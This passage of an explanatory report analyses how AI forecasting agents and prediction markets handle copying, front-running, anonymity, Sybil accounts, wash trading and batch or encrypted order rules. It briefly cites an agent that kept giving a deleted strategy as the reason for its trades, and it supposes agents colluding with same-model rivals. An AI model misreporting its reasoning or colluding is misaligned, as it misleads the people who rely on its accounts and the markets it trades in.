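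| GLM 4.7 | 0.2072 | −0.0077 ± 0.0038 | 0.0063 | 0.0477 |
| Random forecasts | 0.3384 | −0.1390 ± 0.0192 | 0.0959 | 0.0091 |

All five models were far better than random, but none was clearly better than the market. The three positive scores could easily be luck, and GLM's negative score is borderline statistically significant. A program that copied the market price would have finished ahead of both Grok and GLM.

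The results also varied by subject. Claude's Alpha was 0.0148 on cryptocurrency questions, but no model beat the market on geopolitics. The researchers think late news helped Claude on the cryptocurrency questions. These subsets contain at most 84 questions each, so the differences may not last.

A longer test could show whether the small advantages are real. Confirming a true Alpha of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts by the study's formula, and confirming one of 0.0049, Claude's score, would take about 5,800. But the formula assumes that an agent typically differs from the market by 15 points. Claude's scores varied less than half as much as this assumption implies, so about 170 rounds, or 1,200 forecasts, might be enough.

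### Agents that track the market

The Brier score has three components:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability error − resolution

To calculate them, the researchers sorted each agent's forecasts into ten groups by probability. Reliability error measures how far the forecasts in each group were from how often those events happened. If events that an agent forecasts at around 70% happen only half the time, its reliability error is high. Resolution measures how well the agent separates likely events from unlikely ones. An agent that forecasts 50% for every question has a resolution of zero. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.25 for every agent.

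An agent can therefore beat the market by having higher resolution or lower reliability error. Claude had higher resolution than the market, which outweighed its less reliable probabilities. Gemini's resolution was about the same as the market's, but its probabilities were more reliable. The components don't add up exactly because forecasts within a group differ. For GPT-5.2, the components imply an Alpha of 0.0010 instead of 0.0041, so they can't explain most of its apparent advantage.

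Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that Grok and GLM relied heavily on the market price in their published reasoning. They describe both models as copying the price with added noise, and say this gave them much lower resolution than the market. GLM's resolution was much lower, but Grok's was 0.0585, slightly above the market's 0.0581, so the decomposition doesn't support their explanation for Grok.

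The Alpha formula supports it better. If the market price is right and an agent adds a random error to it, the agent's expected Alpha is minus the square of that error. Typical errors of about 4 points would account for Grok's score, and errors of about 9 points would account for GLM's. An agent that starts from the market price and adjusts it without new information would therefore do worse on average than one that copies it exactly.

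### Copying among Bittensor's validators

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, has tried delayed disclosure where copying was profitable. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets, each for a particular task, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Miners do the task and validators score their work, and each group receives 41% of the subnet's newly issued currency. Validators, like forecasters, can save work by copying others' estimates, although Bittensor is not a betting market.

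The network pays validators more when their scores are close to the consensus. Suppose the consensus gives two miners 0.5 each, and an honest validator gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The formula lowers any score above the consensus to the consensus value, so the honest validator gets credit for 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A validator that copies the consensus gets the full 1.0. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that copiers could earn more per unit of currency staked with them than any honest validator, and also avoid the cost of evaluating miners.

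The Bittensor network can hide validators' scores until they are out of date. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, last updated in August 2026, describes a version that encrypts the scores so that even the validators can't unlock them early. An independent network called Drand releases the key on schedule, and the scores then open automatically. The feature is off by default, so each subnet's owner has to turn it on.

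Delaying the release of scores deters copying only if the correct scores keep changing. Opentensor's working paper gives an example in which miners' quality switches randomly between two states, with even odds each round. A copier using the previous round's scores is wrong half the time. If it loses ε each time it is wrong, it loses ε/2 a round on average, so honest evaluation is worthwhile only if it costs less than ε/2 a round. If the best miners stay the same for weeks, old scores remain accurate and copying is still profitable.

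Opentensor tested the idea in a simulation with about two days of real data from 30 subnets. It added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus, then tried delays of up to 22.8 hours. In 20 subnets, at least one of these delays reduced the copier's return below that of the median validator, but none did in the other ten. In most of those 20, extending the delay beyond about six hours made little further difference.

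Copying remained worthwhile in all 30 subnets, because the copier always earned more than 82% of the median return. A validator could earn about that much by giving up validating and placing its stake with another validator, which would take an 18% commission. These returns leave out the cost of honest evaluation, which copiers avoid, so they understate how attractive copying is.

There is little evidence on whether copying has fallen since then. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes TrustedStake, a staking company, saying that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators is "now negligible". TrustedStake has a commercial interest in the claim and partly credits its own system for the change. Equal returns would still favour copiers, since they avoid the cost of evaluation.

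Unlike Bittensor, a forecasting tournament scores forecasts against real outcomes instead of rewarding agreement, and it can keep forecasts sealed until submissions close. Old forecasts are useful to a copier only if the tournament asks similar questions again.

### Ways around a sealed forecast

**Agents that don't reveal.** An agent may seal a forecast and then refuse to reveal it if later news suggests it was wrong. In the example above, agent A's forecast of 0.70 had an expected Alpha of 0.01. If A could wait for the outcome and reveal only the forecasts that turned out well, its published average Alpha would be 0.07. Foresight Arena asks agents to reveal soon after the deadline, but news may arrive before they do.

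In earlier versions of Bittensor's system, validators could wait for others to reveal their scores and then decide whether revealing their own would help them. Opentensor's original design kept a validator's previous scores if it failed to reveal new ones. A tournament that replaced missing forecasts with the market price would give them an Alpha of 0, still better than the −0.13 A would get for a wrong forecast. Giving missing forecasts the worst possible score would remove the temptation to withhold them, but would also punish an honest agent whose server failed. Automatic opening removes the temptation without punishing that agent.

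Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for an agent that never reveals what it hashed, although they claim that an agent's record can't be "selectively reported". Unopened hashes still remain on the blockchain, so a careful observer can count them.

**Leaks before commitment.** A hash protects a forecast only once the agent has produced the forecast, so it can't prevent the leaks through model providers and routing services described earlier. The language-model agent that Foresight Arena supplies sends its requests through OpenRouter, a routing service. Forecasting in the last ten minutes limits how long a leak is useful, as does Metaculus's 1.5-hour window. None of these measures prevents an agent's operator from sharing the forecast deliberately.

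One developer can enter many accounts with different forecasts and advertise whichever does best. Suppose it runs 20 accounts that are exactly as good as the market, and their scores vary independently by chance as much as Claude's did. After 50 rounds, the best account would have an Alpha of about 0.0067 on average, higher than any of the five models achieved.

Metaculus allows each user only one bot that can win prizes, and requires developers to let its staff inspect their code. Its general competition rules also ban entering more than once with different email addresses or devices. These rules depend on an operator that can investigate people. Foresight Arena limits each agent to one submission a round, but anyone can register another address. Its permanent public records help only if buyers know which addresses have the same owner.

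Foresight Arena's hash covers an agent's forecasts but not its reasoning, which the agent can upload separately. The hash therefore can't prove that the agent wrote its reasoning before the deadline. An agent could publish a more impressive explanation once it knew the outcome. If it uploaded its real reasoning too early, rivals might be able to read it.

A tournament could fix this by including a hash of the reasoning in the sealed text. The hash would prove when the agent wrote the explanation, but not that it is the real reason for the forecast. Barton and colleagues describe an agent that kept citing a deleted strategy in the reasons it wrote at the time of each trade. Sealing those reasons would have preserved the same misleading account.

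### Why continuous markets need open trades

A tournament can score each forecast separately, so no agent needs to know what the others submitted. In a continuous market, each trade changes the price of the next one, so traders need to know about earlier trades. In the earlier LMSR example, agent A's purchase of 84.7 shares moved the price from 0.50 to 0.70. If the market maker hid the purchase by continuing to sell at 0.50, its losses would no longer be limited. If it charged the next buyer 0.70, the new price would reveal A's trade.

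A parimutuel pool can keep every bet sealed until the end because it doesn't need a price while betting is open. Chainlink's *mask-prediction* page describes a small demonstration in which bettors submit a hash of their bets along with their stake, and reveal them only after the system has decided the outcome. A losing bettor gains nothing by refusing to reveal, because the stake is already in the pool. But nobody can see the odds before betting, so agents with the same good estimate can all make bets that lose money on average, like the ten late bettors described earlier.

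Sealed forecasts also go out of date. This matters little for a question open for 1.5 hours, but an election market may run for months. Metaculus (2026) doesn't require bots to update their forecasts in its regular bot tournaments, but it expects continuous updates in its separate Market Pulse contests. An agent could seal a new forecast each day, but the public would see none of them until the tournament opened them.

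The largest drawback of sealing forecasts is that agents can't learn from one another. In Galanis's Hard market, three sealed forecasts would all have been 0.25, although the agents' combined information was enough to determine that the answer was Yes. With open trading, the median price reached 0.73.

Sealing is therefore better suited to contests that measure each agent's skill than to markets that pool what agents know. A market that needs a live price can still hide each order until it executes, for example by encrypting orders or executing them in batches.

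## What does hiding the agents' identities achieve?

A market with a live price has to show its trades, but it can hide who made them. An agent would still see that someone bought 85 Yes shares, but it would have to judge from the purchase alone whether the buyer is worth following.

Pre-trade anonymity hides who posted an order that is waiting to be filled, and post-trade anonymity hides who took part in a completed trade. Polymarket offers only pre-trade anonymity, and identifies traders by their wallet addresses after a trade. These addresses are pseudonyms, but each has a trading history that others can copy without knowing the trader's legal name.

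### What an agent can learn from a name

The most obvious use of an agent's name is to look up its past accuracy. Suppose an event has even odds and two agents trade on it equally often, one reading the evidence correctly 80% of the time and the other 55%. An observer who sees which agent bought Yes puts the probability of Yes at 0.80 or 0.55. Without names, the observer puts it at 0.675 after any Yes purchase. Anyone copying the trades then copies both agents equally often, but the observer's forecasts also get worse, with the expected Brier score rising from 0.204 to 0.219.

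Order size can still reveal a successful agent. In the LMSR markets that Begin and colleagues ran, every agent started with $100 and kept its winnings. Agents usually stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, so at a price of 0.50 they spent 40% to 50% of their money. If a single purchase lifts the price from 0.50 to 0.775, the pricing formula implies that the buyer spent $80, so it had between $160 and $200 and had almost certainly won earlier bets.

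A name can also help other traders guess whether an order is based on private information and whether more orders will follow. Foucault, Moinas and Theissen (2005), in *Does Anonymity Matter in Electronic Limit Order Markets?*, quote a complaint from the Australian Stock Exchange that some traders were second-guessing price movements based on particular brokers' trades. Front-running a single pending order doesn't require a name; agent B in the earlier example needed only the size of A's order. Names are more useful to a back-runner, which has to guess whether the buyer will buy more.

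The timing of trades can help identify an agent even when its name is hidden. Suppose ten agents trade equally often. Agent A's software runs every half-hour, so A makes 90% of its trades in the first minute of each half-hour, while the other nine each make only 10% of theirs in those minutes. An anonymous trade in one of those minutes comes from A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 9 × 0.1), or 50%, compared with 10% for a trade at an unknown time. A second independent clue of the same strength, such as A's usual order size, raises the probability to 90%.

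An operator that knows which model a rival uses can run a copy of it to see how it responds to various trades. Anonymity does little to hide the model, because copies of the same model behave alike. In Lee's pricing experiment, the opening price alone distinguished Gemini sellers from Claude sellers. When nearly all agents use one model, as in Barton and colleagues' second group, a rival can guess which model an agent uses. Where agents post comments, their writing style is another clue, though shared phrases may reveal a common model or template without identifying the account.

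Finally, hiding identities makes cartels harder to enforce, because agents can't tell which rival broke the agreement and have to punish everyone or no one. This doesn't work when there are only two traders, since each can subtract its own order from the total and attribute the rest to its rival. It also doesn't prevent collusion between algorithms that react only to prices.

Some evidence suggests that human dealers collude more easily when their names are visible. Foucault and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, who found that dealers quoted more competitive prices on anonymous electronic networks than on Nasdaq, where their names were visible. Collusion could explain the difference, but so could dealers using the two venues for different kinds of business.

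### Why anonymity can narrow or widen the spread

Anyone who posts an offer to sell gives other traders a free option to buy at that price. Suppose a Yes share is worth 0.50, but news may lift its value to 0.60 before the seller can withdraw the offer. If a fraction p of buyers already have the news, the seller breaks even at an ask of 0.50 + 0.10p. If one buyer in five has the news, the break-even ask is 0.52.

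Hiding the buyers' names forces the seller to charge them all the same price. Suppose a hedger, who never has news, and a specialist, who has news for 40% of its purchases, buy equally often. A seller who could see their names would charge the hedger 0.50 and the specialist 0.54, but one who can't see them charges both 0.52. If the hedger finds this too expensive and leaves, the break-even price rises to 0.54. Foucault and colleagues report that earlier research generally found markets less liquid when they hid the names of traders who demand an immediate trade.

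Hiding the names of traders who post offers can have the opposite effect. In Foucault and colleagues' model, one trader posts offers first, and an uninformed dealer then decides whether to undercut them. The first trader may be a dealer who knows whether news is coming, though not whether it will be good or bad. If this dealer posts a wide spread, the second dealer may infer that news is coming and decide not to undercut. The informed dealer can therefore bluff by posting a wide spread when no news is coming, and earn more on each trade. When the market hides names, the second dealer can't tell whether a wide spread came from an informed trader, so the bluff is less convincing and the informed dealer tries it less often.

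How often the second dealer undercuts a wide spread depends on β, the probability that the first trader is informed. When names are visible, it undercuts three-quarters of the time if the first trader is informed and always if not, so the overall probability is 1 − β/4. When names are hidden, it always undercuts if β is below a threshold, and undercuts three-quarters of the time if β is above it.

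Suppose the threshold lies between 20% and 80%. When β is 20%, anonymity raises the rate of undercutting from 95% to 100%. When β is 80%, anonymity lowers the rate from 80% to 75%, because the second dealer now treats every wide spread as a warning. Anonymity therefore narrows spreads when few of the traders posting offers are informed and widens them when most are. In an intermediate range, small trades become cheaper and large ones more expensive.

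By this reasoning, anonymity should work well in a market where most of the agents posting offers read the same public news, but it could backfire where many of them have private sources.

### What happened when exchanges removed names

The Paris stock exchange stopped showing brokers' identification codes on waiting orders on 23 April 2001. Foucault, Moinas and Theissen used the change to test their model in *Does Anonymity Matter in Electronic Limit Order Markets?* (2007). The 2005 working paper version gives detailed results for 39 large companies in the CAC 40 index. The exchange had never revealed who took part in completed trades in these shares, so the change affected only pre-trade anonymity.

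| Average per share | 14 trading days before | 14 trading days in May | 14 trading days in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | €0.177 | €0.146 | €0.112 |
| Effective spread | €0.154 | €0.129 | €0.097 |

The effective spread is twice the gap between the price a trader paid or received and the midpoint of the quotes just before the trade. Lower share prices in July and lower volatility in both later periods caused part of the narrowing. After adjustment for these factors and for trading volume, anonymity was associated with a fall of about €0.02 in both measures, or 11% of the original quoted spread. The rule applied to every share at once, so there were no unaffected shares for comparison.

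The narrower spreads made trading cheaper, but they were also a much weaker signal of how far prices were about to move. Before the change, each extra cent of spread went with a price move about 0.64 cents larger in the following half-hour. By July, the figure was about 0.07 cents. The model predicts this too, because uninformed dealers set the best prices more often when names are hidden.

Results were similar in Australia, where Comerton-Forde and Tang (2009), in *Anonymity, liquidity and fragmentation*, found that spreads fell and the quantity on offer rose after the exchange removed broker names from its order book. But Poskitt, Marsden and colleagues (2011), in *The introduction of broker anonymity on the New Zealand Exchange*, found that effective spreads rose across the country's 50 leading shares. The cost of trading against better-informed people also rose, as in the example of the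 hedger and the specialist. The New Zealand exchange still gained business from Australia in shares listed in both countries, so some traders evidently valued anonymity despite the wider spreads.

Hiding names after a trade has produced conflicting results too. Meling (2021), in *Anonymous Trading in Equities*, estimates that post-trade anonymity in Oslo cut spreads by 40% and raised trading volume by more than 50%, mostly because institutions traded more. He used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just either side of a cut-off and gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Yet Waisburd, in a 2003 study that Foucault and colleagues cite, found wider spreads and smaller quantities on offer in Paris when the exchange hid traders' names after a trade.

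This disagreement matters for Polymarket, which already has the pre-trade anonymity that Paris introduced. Polymarket could still hide wallets after a trade, but evidence from human traders is split on whether that brings a large benefit or some harm. Pham and Westerholm (2013), in *A survey of research into broker identity and limit order book transparency*, call the effects of transparency rules "far reaching but complex".

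Hiding an agent's identity may also remove more information than hiding a broker's. A broker's code covers orders from many clients with different reasons to trade, whereas an agent's label usually covers a single strategy. Hiding the agent's label could therefore have a larger effect, in either direction.

### What language models do with a name

Three trading experiments come close to testing how language models use other traders' identities, but none isolates the effect of identity. Galanis's second wave of markets gave agents every trader's intelligence score along with other information. The Alpha Arena contest that showed models their rivals' rankings ran each model only once. Hansen and Lee's agents had no record of which traders were usually right, and agents that mostly ignore others' trades would have little use for their names anyway.

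None of these experiments put the same agents in the same market with and without names, as the exchanges did with human traders. A good test would have three versions: correct names with past records, no names, and shuffled names. If agents followed a highly ranked name even when it was attached to someone else's order, they would be deferring to the name itself. If they did better with correct names than with none, the records would be giving them useful information.

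Such a test should also vary whether agents know that a rival runs on the same model, because knowing this could lead to collusion. In Dou and colleagues' two-trader example, competing traders each buy 166.7 units and members of a cartel each buy 125. Suppose agent A knows that B has the same model, instructions and information, and concludes that B will buy whatever A buys. A's most profitable order is then 125, without any message or threat of punishment. If A instead thinks there is a 50% chance that B will match its order and a 50% chance that B will buy 166.7, its best order is about 139. These calculations assume that A acts on such beliefs, but language models may not reason this way when they trade.

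### The case for visible names

A good record is useful only if it stays attached to the agent that earned it. Foresight Arena identifies each agent by a token on a public blockchain registry and stores the agent's results over time in a second registry. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that buyers can check such a record without trusting the organiser.

The record has to be long because even after 50 rounds, the best model's small lead over the market could have been luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect that 200 rounds, about a year of the tournament, would be enough to reliably detect an advantage of 0.01.

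Even a long record may mislead a buyer, because the agent that earned it may no longer be the one for sale. A developer can replace the model behind an address, and tokens of this kind can usually be transferred to a new owner. Public records also make copying easier. Foresight Arena's designers plan to add a "social copying layer", and the scores that help a customer choose a forecaster would also help a copier choose whom to follow.

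Visible names also help observers decide how much weight to give agreement among agents. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of independent forecasters and consider disclosing which model each agent runs on. An observer who knew that eight agreeing agents were copies of one model could give that agreement less weight.

To measure these correlations in its own market, a platform has to match each agent's answers across many questions, so it needs to keep lasting identities in its records, even if traders never see them. It also needs a way to check which models operators say they use, since an operator can switch models without telling anyone.

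### One owner posing as many agents

In a Sybil attack, one person operates several accounts that appear to be independent. Under the LMSR, splitting a purchase among ten accounts doesn't change its total cost, but it makes one person's judgement look like ten separate ones. In the earlier example of a cascade at a fixed price, two purchases were enough to make an agent with a bad signal buy, and one person with two accounts could make both.

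An owner can also trade with itself, a practice called wash trading. Suppose the best bid on an order book is 0.55 and the best ask is 0.75. The owner offers shares at 0.70 from one account and buys them with another. Its total holdings stay the same and it pays only the fees, but the latest trade price is now 0.70 and the reported volume has risen.

The same trick can produce a false trading record. If the first account sells 1,000 shares to the second at 0.56 and buys them back at 0.74, the second shows a profit of $180. The owner of both accounts has gained nothing, but a copier that picks accounts from a profit ranking may follow the second one. The owner risks another trader accepting either offer first.

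Hiding names makes these patterns harder for outsiders to detect, since they can't see that the same two accounts keep trading with each other. Showing public wallet addresses doesn't prevent the patterns, though, because anyone can create more addresses. The most important factor is whether the operator knows who owns each account. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to add staking to Foresight Arena, which would require participants to lock up money and could make each extra identity more expensive.

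Payment rules can also remove some of the reward for splitting activity across accounts. *Automated Market Making for Energy Sharing* (Fabi, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a local electricity market where each household's payment depends on its own supply or use and on everyone's totals, not on its identity. Payments are proportional to quantity, so a household that divided its purchases between two accounts would pay the same in total. A contest that gives prizes to the best accounts, however, rewards splitting, as in the earlier example of a developer with 20 accounts.

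### Designs between full anonymity and public names

| Design | What rivals can still learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New pseudonym each round | Behaviour within the round, and habits that carry over | No public record of skill |
| Only the operator knows the names | Habits | Traders must trust the operator |
| Names appear after a delay | Past trades and records | Rivals can still anticipate trading that lasts longer than the delay |
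| Each trader chooses | The names of those who don't hide | Hiding may itself look suspicious |
| Model families in aggregate | The odds that a rival uses a given model | Nobody can tell which trades came from copies |

Giving agents new pseudonyms each round hides their identities only if nothing else links one round to the next. An agent that carries its winnings forward can be recognised by its order sizes, so a tournament should give everyone the same starting balance each round. On a public blockchain, a transfer from the old wallet to the new one would reveal the link. New pseudonyms also make Sybil attacks easier unless the operator limits each owner to one per round.

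An operator can combine these pseudonyms with a private list of owners. Rivals then see a new label each round, while the operator can still block self-trading, measure correlations between agents and calculate long-run scores. It could also certify an agent's score to a prospective customer without publishing the underlying trades. However, the operator then holds information that would be valuable to a front-runner.

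Global Custodian's *Post Trade Anonymity To Be Introduced On Oslo Børs 2 June 2008* (2008) describes a system in which Oslo's exchange left the names out of the live trade feed and published them after the market closed the same day. Meling's estimates appear to come from this reform, which would mean that hiding names for a few hours was enough to have a large effect. A prediction market could withhold the names until the event is decided. Agents would still build public records, but nobody could use the names to copy a position while the market was open.

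Some exchanges let brokers choose whether to show their names. Comerton-Forde, Putniņš and Tang (2011), in *Why Do Traders Choose to Trade Anonymously?*, studied one such exchange and found that most trading was not anonymous. Traders reduced their costs by hiding only when it helped them. An agent with no private information may prefer to show its name so that others will trade with it on better terms. But if all the uninformed agents do this, other traders will suspect that anyone still hiding has private information.

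Publishing only the total trading volume for each model family would warn observers about shared errors without labelling individual accounts. A platform might report that 60% of last week's volume came from agents running on one company's models. These totals hide which model each agent uses only if the market is large and varied. If nearly every agent uses the same model, observers can guess most agents' model correctly. In a market with two agents, each can work out the other's model by subtracting its own volume from the totals.

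## Can trading and payment rules make copying and front-running unprofitable?

Anonymity doesn't protect agent A from agent B in the front-running example, because B only needs to know the size of A's order and trade ahead of it. A market can remove the advantage of being first by changing how it executes orders. It can also change what it pays for, so that a copied forecast earns less than an original one.

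### Batch auctions

In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders over an interval and executes them together at one price. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed running one as often as every tenth of a second. The exchange sets the price at which buyers want as much as sellers offer. If orders at exactly that price exceed the available quantity, the exchange fills them in proportion to their size, so arriving earlier in the interval brings no advantage.

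The proposal was a response to races between fast trading firms. Suppose a seller is offering 100 Yes shares at 0.52 when public news raises their value to 0.60. On a continuous exchange, the first buyer to arrive makes a profit of 8. In a batch auction, the seller has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If it doesn't, buyers who have all seen the news must outbid one another, and the price rises towards 0.60. Budish and colleagues found that competition on continuous exchanges had raised the speed firms needed to exploit such opportunities, but had not made the opportunities smaller or rarer.

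### The front-running example in one batch

The simplest way for an automated market maker to price a batch of orders is to charge every trader the average cost per share. If A and B each order 84.7 Yes shares, the LMSR charges 117.0 for the whole batch, or 58.5 each, and the price of a Yes share rises from 0.50 to 0.845. If the probability of Yes is 0.70, each agent's shares have an expected value of 59.3, so each agent expects a profit of about 0.8.

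B can no longer trade ahead of A, and buying and selling within the same batch earns it nothing. But its copy still removes most of the 8.2 that A would have expected to earn alone. B gains only 0.8 and the market maker keeps 6.6, because the two orders together push the price far above 0.70. B would do better with a smaller order of 46 shares, expecting to earn about 2.2 and leaving A with 4.0.

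Charging the average cost also leaves B a possible profit in the next batch. The price is now 0.845, so B could sell its shares for 65.9 and gain 7.4. The gain isn't guaranteed, because others may also think 0.845 is too high and sell. If A sells all its shares in the same batch, both agents get back what they paid.

Another rule charges everyone the market maker's price at the end of the batch. Peng (2026), in *Uniform-Price Mechanism Design for Automated Market Makers*, attributes this design to Canidio and Fritsch, who proposed it for blockchain exchanges. In the LMSR example, A and B would each pay 71.6. If B then sold alone in the next batch, it would receive 59.3 and lose 12.3 on the attack.

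This rule also makes honest trading less profitable. If A were alone and bought until the price reached 0.70, it would pay 0.70 for every share and expect no profit. It does best by buying about 41 shares, which moves the price to 0.60 and gives it an expected profit of 4.1. Like the informed trader in Kyle's model, A now leaves half of its information out of the price.

Small traders may also pay more. *Do backrun auctions protect traders? (2024)* points out that a uniform price spreads the effect of a large order across the smaller ones. Buying 10 shares from the opening price of 0.50 costs 5.1 alone, but about 6.1 when the order is batched with A's and charged at the batch's average cost.

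A single price doesn't guarantee honest orders either, since traders can misstate how much they want and what they would pay. Peng studied rules that make honesty on both points every trader's best strategy, for batches with a common type of blockchain market maker. If the largest permitted order is 100 times the smallest, such a rule can, in the worst case, reduce trading to 3% of what would otherwise be possible. Peng's own design allows much more trading, but some agents may gain by overstating the quantity they want.

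### Leaks that outlast the batch

Batching protects A only if B learns of A's order too late to trade in an earlier batch. If B reads A's plan in time, it can buy in one batch, let A buy in the next, and sell in the one after. If nobody else trades, each order executes alone and B makes the original riskless gain of 14.8.

Batches of a tenth of a second would therefore do little to protect an agent whose reasoning leaks, because a language model may take many seconds to reply. The models in Prediction Arena started a trading cycle only every 15 to 45 minutes. Batches would need to be long enough for an agent to start reasoning after one batch closes and submit its order before the next one closes. B could still copy the order into the same batch, so the market would also need to hide the order until the batch closes.

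Collecting orders in groups, as batch auctions do, doesn't by itself prevent front-running. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, but trades within a block execute one after another at different prices. Aldridge notes that the block's builder sees the orders first, chooses their sequence and can insert its own trades. The builder can therefore front-run other traders' orders.

### What slower prices cost

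Batching delays price discovery, because no new price forms between auctions. Aldridge's survey covers theory, exchange reforms and regulatory evidence on this delay. In a model by Du and Zhu, trading should happen as often as news arrives if the news is scheduled, and much more often if it is unpredictable, so that traders can respond promptly. A market on an inflation figure could therefore hold an auction after each monthly release, while a market on a ceasefire would need frequent auctions throughout.

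The best real-world evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which shortened its auction interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Twu and Wang found mixed effects on how efficiently prices reflected information, but better market quality overall. The exchange switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, keeping auctions only at the open and close, according to The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024).

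Lee, Riccò and Wang studied that second change. They found that trading became cheaper and prices more efficient for shares in small and medium-sized companies, while prices for large companies' shares became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more. The switch came during the pandemic sell-off, so unusual trading may explain part of the difference.

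The Taiwanese results suggest that batching does the most harm in thinly traded assets, which would include contracts in many prediction markets. But in an older model by Madhavan, pooling orders can keep a market open when traders' information is so unequal that continuous trading would break down, which is a reason to use batching even in thinly traded markets.

Critics also expect batching to drive away some of the firms that post offers. *Augmenting Batch Exchanges with Constant Function Market Makers (2022)* reports their argument that firms profiting from speed on continuous exchanges would have no reason to take part in batch exchanges.

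Many European batch auctions avoid the problem of slow prices by using prices from other venues. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to outside reference prices. About 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. A prediction market could not do this for a question that no other venue lists.

### Random order and shared snapshots

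A market can also execute orders one at a time in a random sequence. If A and B each order 84.7 shares, whoever goes first pays 51.1 and the other pays 65.9. The average is 58.5, the same as in the batch, so randomizing the sequence doesn't make copying less profitable on average.

Executing orders in a random sequence makes front-running a gamble, but B can improve its odds by submitting more orders. Suppose B submits ten orders from ten accounts, each with a price limit of 0.70. The probability that at least one is ahead of A's order is 10/11. The first of B's orders to execute raises the price to 0.70, so the others can't execute, and A's order, which has no price limit, then raises the price to 0.845. If A goes first, none of B's orders executes and B loses nothing. A random sequence therefore works only if the operator limits how many orders each owner can submit. Traders also have to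 trust whoever draws the sequence or be able to check the draw.

With a shared snapshot, every agent sees the same earlier state of the market and no trades from the current round. This prevents copying within a round, provided nobody gets newer data. But agents with similar estimates can all buy the same shares because they look cheap, and overpay. For example, if ten agents see a price of 0.50 and each order 84.7 shares, each pays 77.8 on average for shares it values at 59.3.

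Price limits prevent this overshoot. If all ten agents set a limit of 0.70, they can split the 84.7 shares and each expect a profit of about 0.8. Agents should therefore submit a maximum price along with a quantity, which Galanis's experimental market did not allow. Trading from a snapshot also slows learning, because agents can't see one another's trades until the next round.

### Dark venues

A dark pool matches orders continuously, like an ordinary exchange, but hides waiting orders and publishes only completed trades. B can't read A's order before it executes, but B can still copy the trade after it is published.

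*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) argues that dark pools can serve traders better than open exchanges or batch auctions. In the model, traders who can see the order book waste time delaying or rushing their orders to get a better place in the queue. Hiding the book removes this incentive. Batch auctions do worst because even urgent traders must wait, on average, half the interval between auctions, and some orders may go unfilled.

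In a simulation of 20,000 traders, the total benefit to traders was 17% higher in the dark pool than on the open exchange, and 52% higher on the open exchange than in batch auctions. About 46% of traders took part in the dark pool, 44% in the open exchange and 40% in the batch auctions. This ranking holds only when the market is reasonably busy. In very thin markets, the dark pool still produced more benefit than the open exchange, but the exchange no longer reliably produced more than batch auctions.

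This measure treats a bad price as a transfer from one trader to another, so it gives no value to an accurate public forecast, which is what matters most in a prediction market. The simulated batches were also long enough for about five traders to arrive in each, and much shorter batches would reduce the cost of waiting. Aldridge has a commercial interest in the question, as an affiliate of a company developing a dark pool for blockchains.

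Dark pools also rely on open markets for reference prices. If most trading on a question moved to dark pools, the open-market price would become a poor guide for traders in both venues.

The operator of a dark pool can see every order, so traders have to trust it not to leak them. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) proposes writing a market's rules in a formal language, so that people can prove, for example, that trades follow the promised priority. Such a proof could show that the software matches A's order fairly, but not that the operator's staff keep it secret.

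A trader can instead ask a few dealers privately for a price, which keeps the order off a public book. But every dealer it asks learns what it wants to trade, including those that don't get the trade. Aldridge's survey cites evidence that customers trading one type of credit derivative usually contact only a few dealers.

### Encrypted orders

Encryption can hide an order even from the party that sequences the orders. A submits an encrypted order, and the market fixes its place in the queue before the keyholders release the key and the order executes. B therefore can't read the order in time to get ahead of it.

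A single keyholder could read encrypted orders early, so designers often split the key. If it takes any seven of ten keyholders to open an order, six dishonest ones can't read it on their own. But if four go offline, nobody can open it. The procedure also adds a delay, and the market has to deal with orders that turn out to be invalid or unfunded.

B can still guess A's trades when they are secret. *Do backrun auctions protect traders?* argues that an attacker can profit from knowing only the likely distribution of pending trades. Suppose B knows that A trades 84.7 shares every half-hour, but not whether A will buy or sell. B buys 84.7 shares just before A trades and sells them just after. B gains 14.8 if A buys and loses 17.4 if A sells, so without fees B breaks even by guessing A's direction correctly about 54% of the time. This is another reason for an agent to randomise its trades.

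| Rule | What it prevents | Whom traders must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch auction | Trading ahead within the interval | The operator, to include every order and keep it sealed | Slower prices |
| Random order | Buying a guaranteed place in the queue | Whoever draws the order and limits accounts | Unpredictable prices |
| Shared snapshot | Reacting to trades in the same round | Whoever distributes the data | Overshooting and slower learning |
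| Dark venue | Reading waiting orders | The operator, which sees them all | Dependence on open markets for prices |
| Encrypted orders | Reading orders before their sequence is fixed | Enough keyholders | Delay and failed orders |

### Paying for accuracy or for improvement

None of these execution rules stops B from learning A's forecast outside the market and submitting it too. Whether copying is profitable depends on how the market or contest rewards forecasts. Suppose a contest pays 1 minus the Brier score, the market price is 0.60, and the true probability is 0.70. A forecasts 0.70, B copies A, and C submits the market price.

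| Agent | Forecast | Expected pay for accuracy | Expected pay for improvement over 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0 |

Paying for accuracy rewards B's copy as much as A's original, and gives C almost 99% of A's pay without doing any research. Paying for improvement over the market price, as Foresight Arena's Alpha Score would, pays C nothing. But it still pays B as much as A, because both beat the same benchmark.

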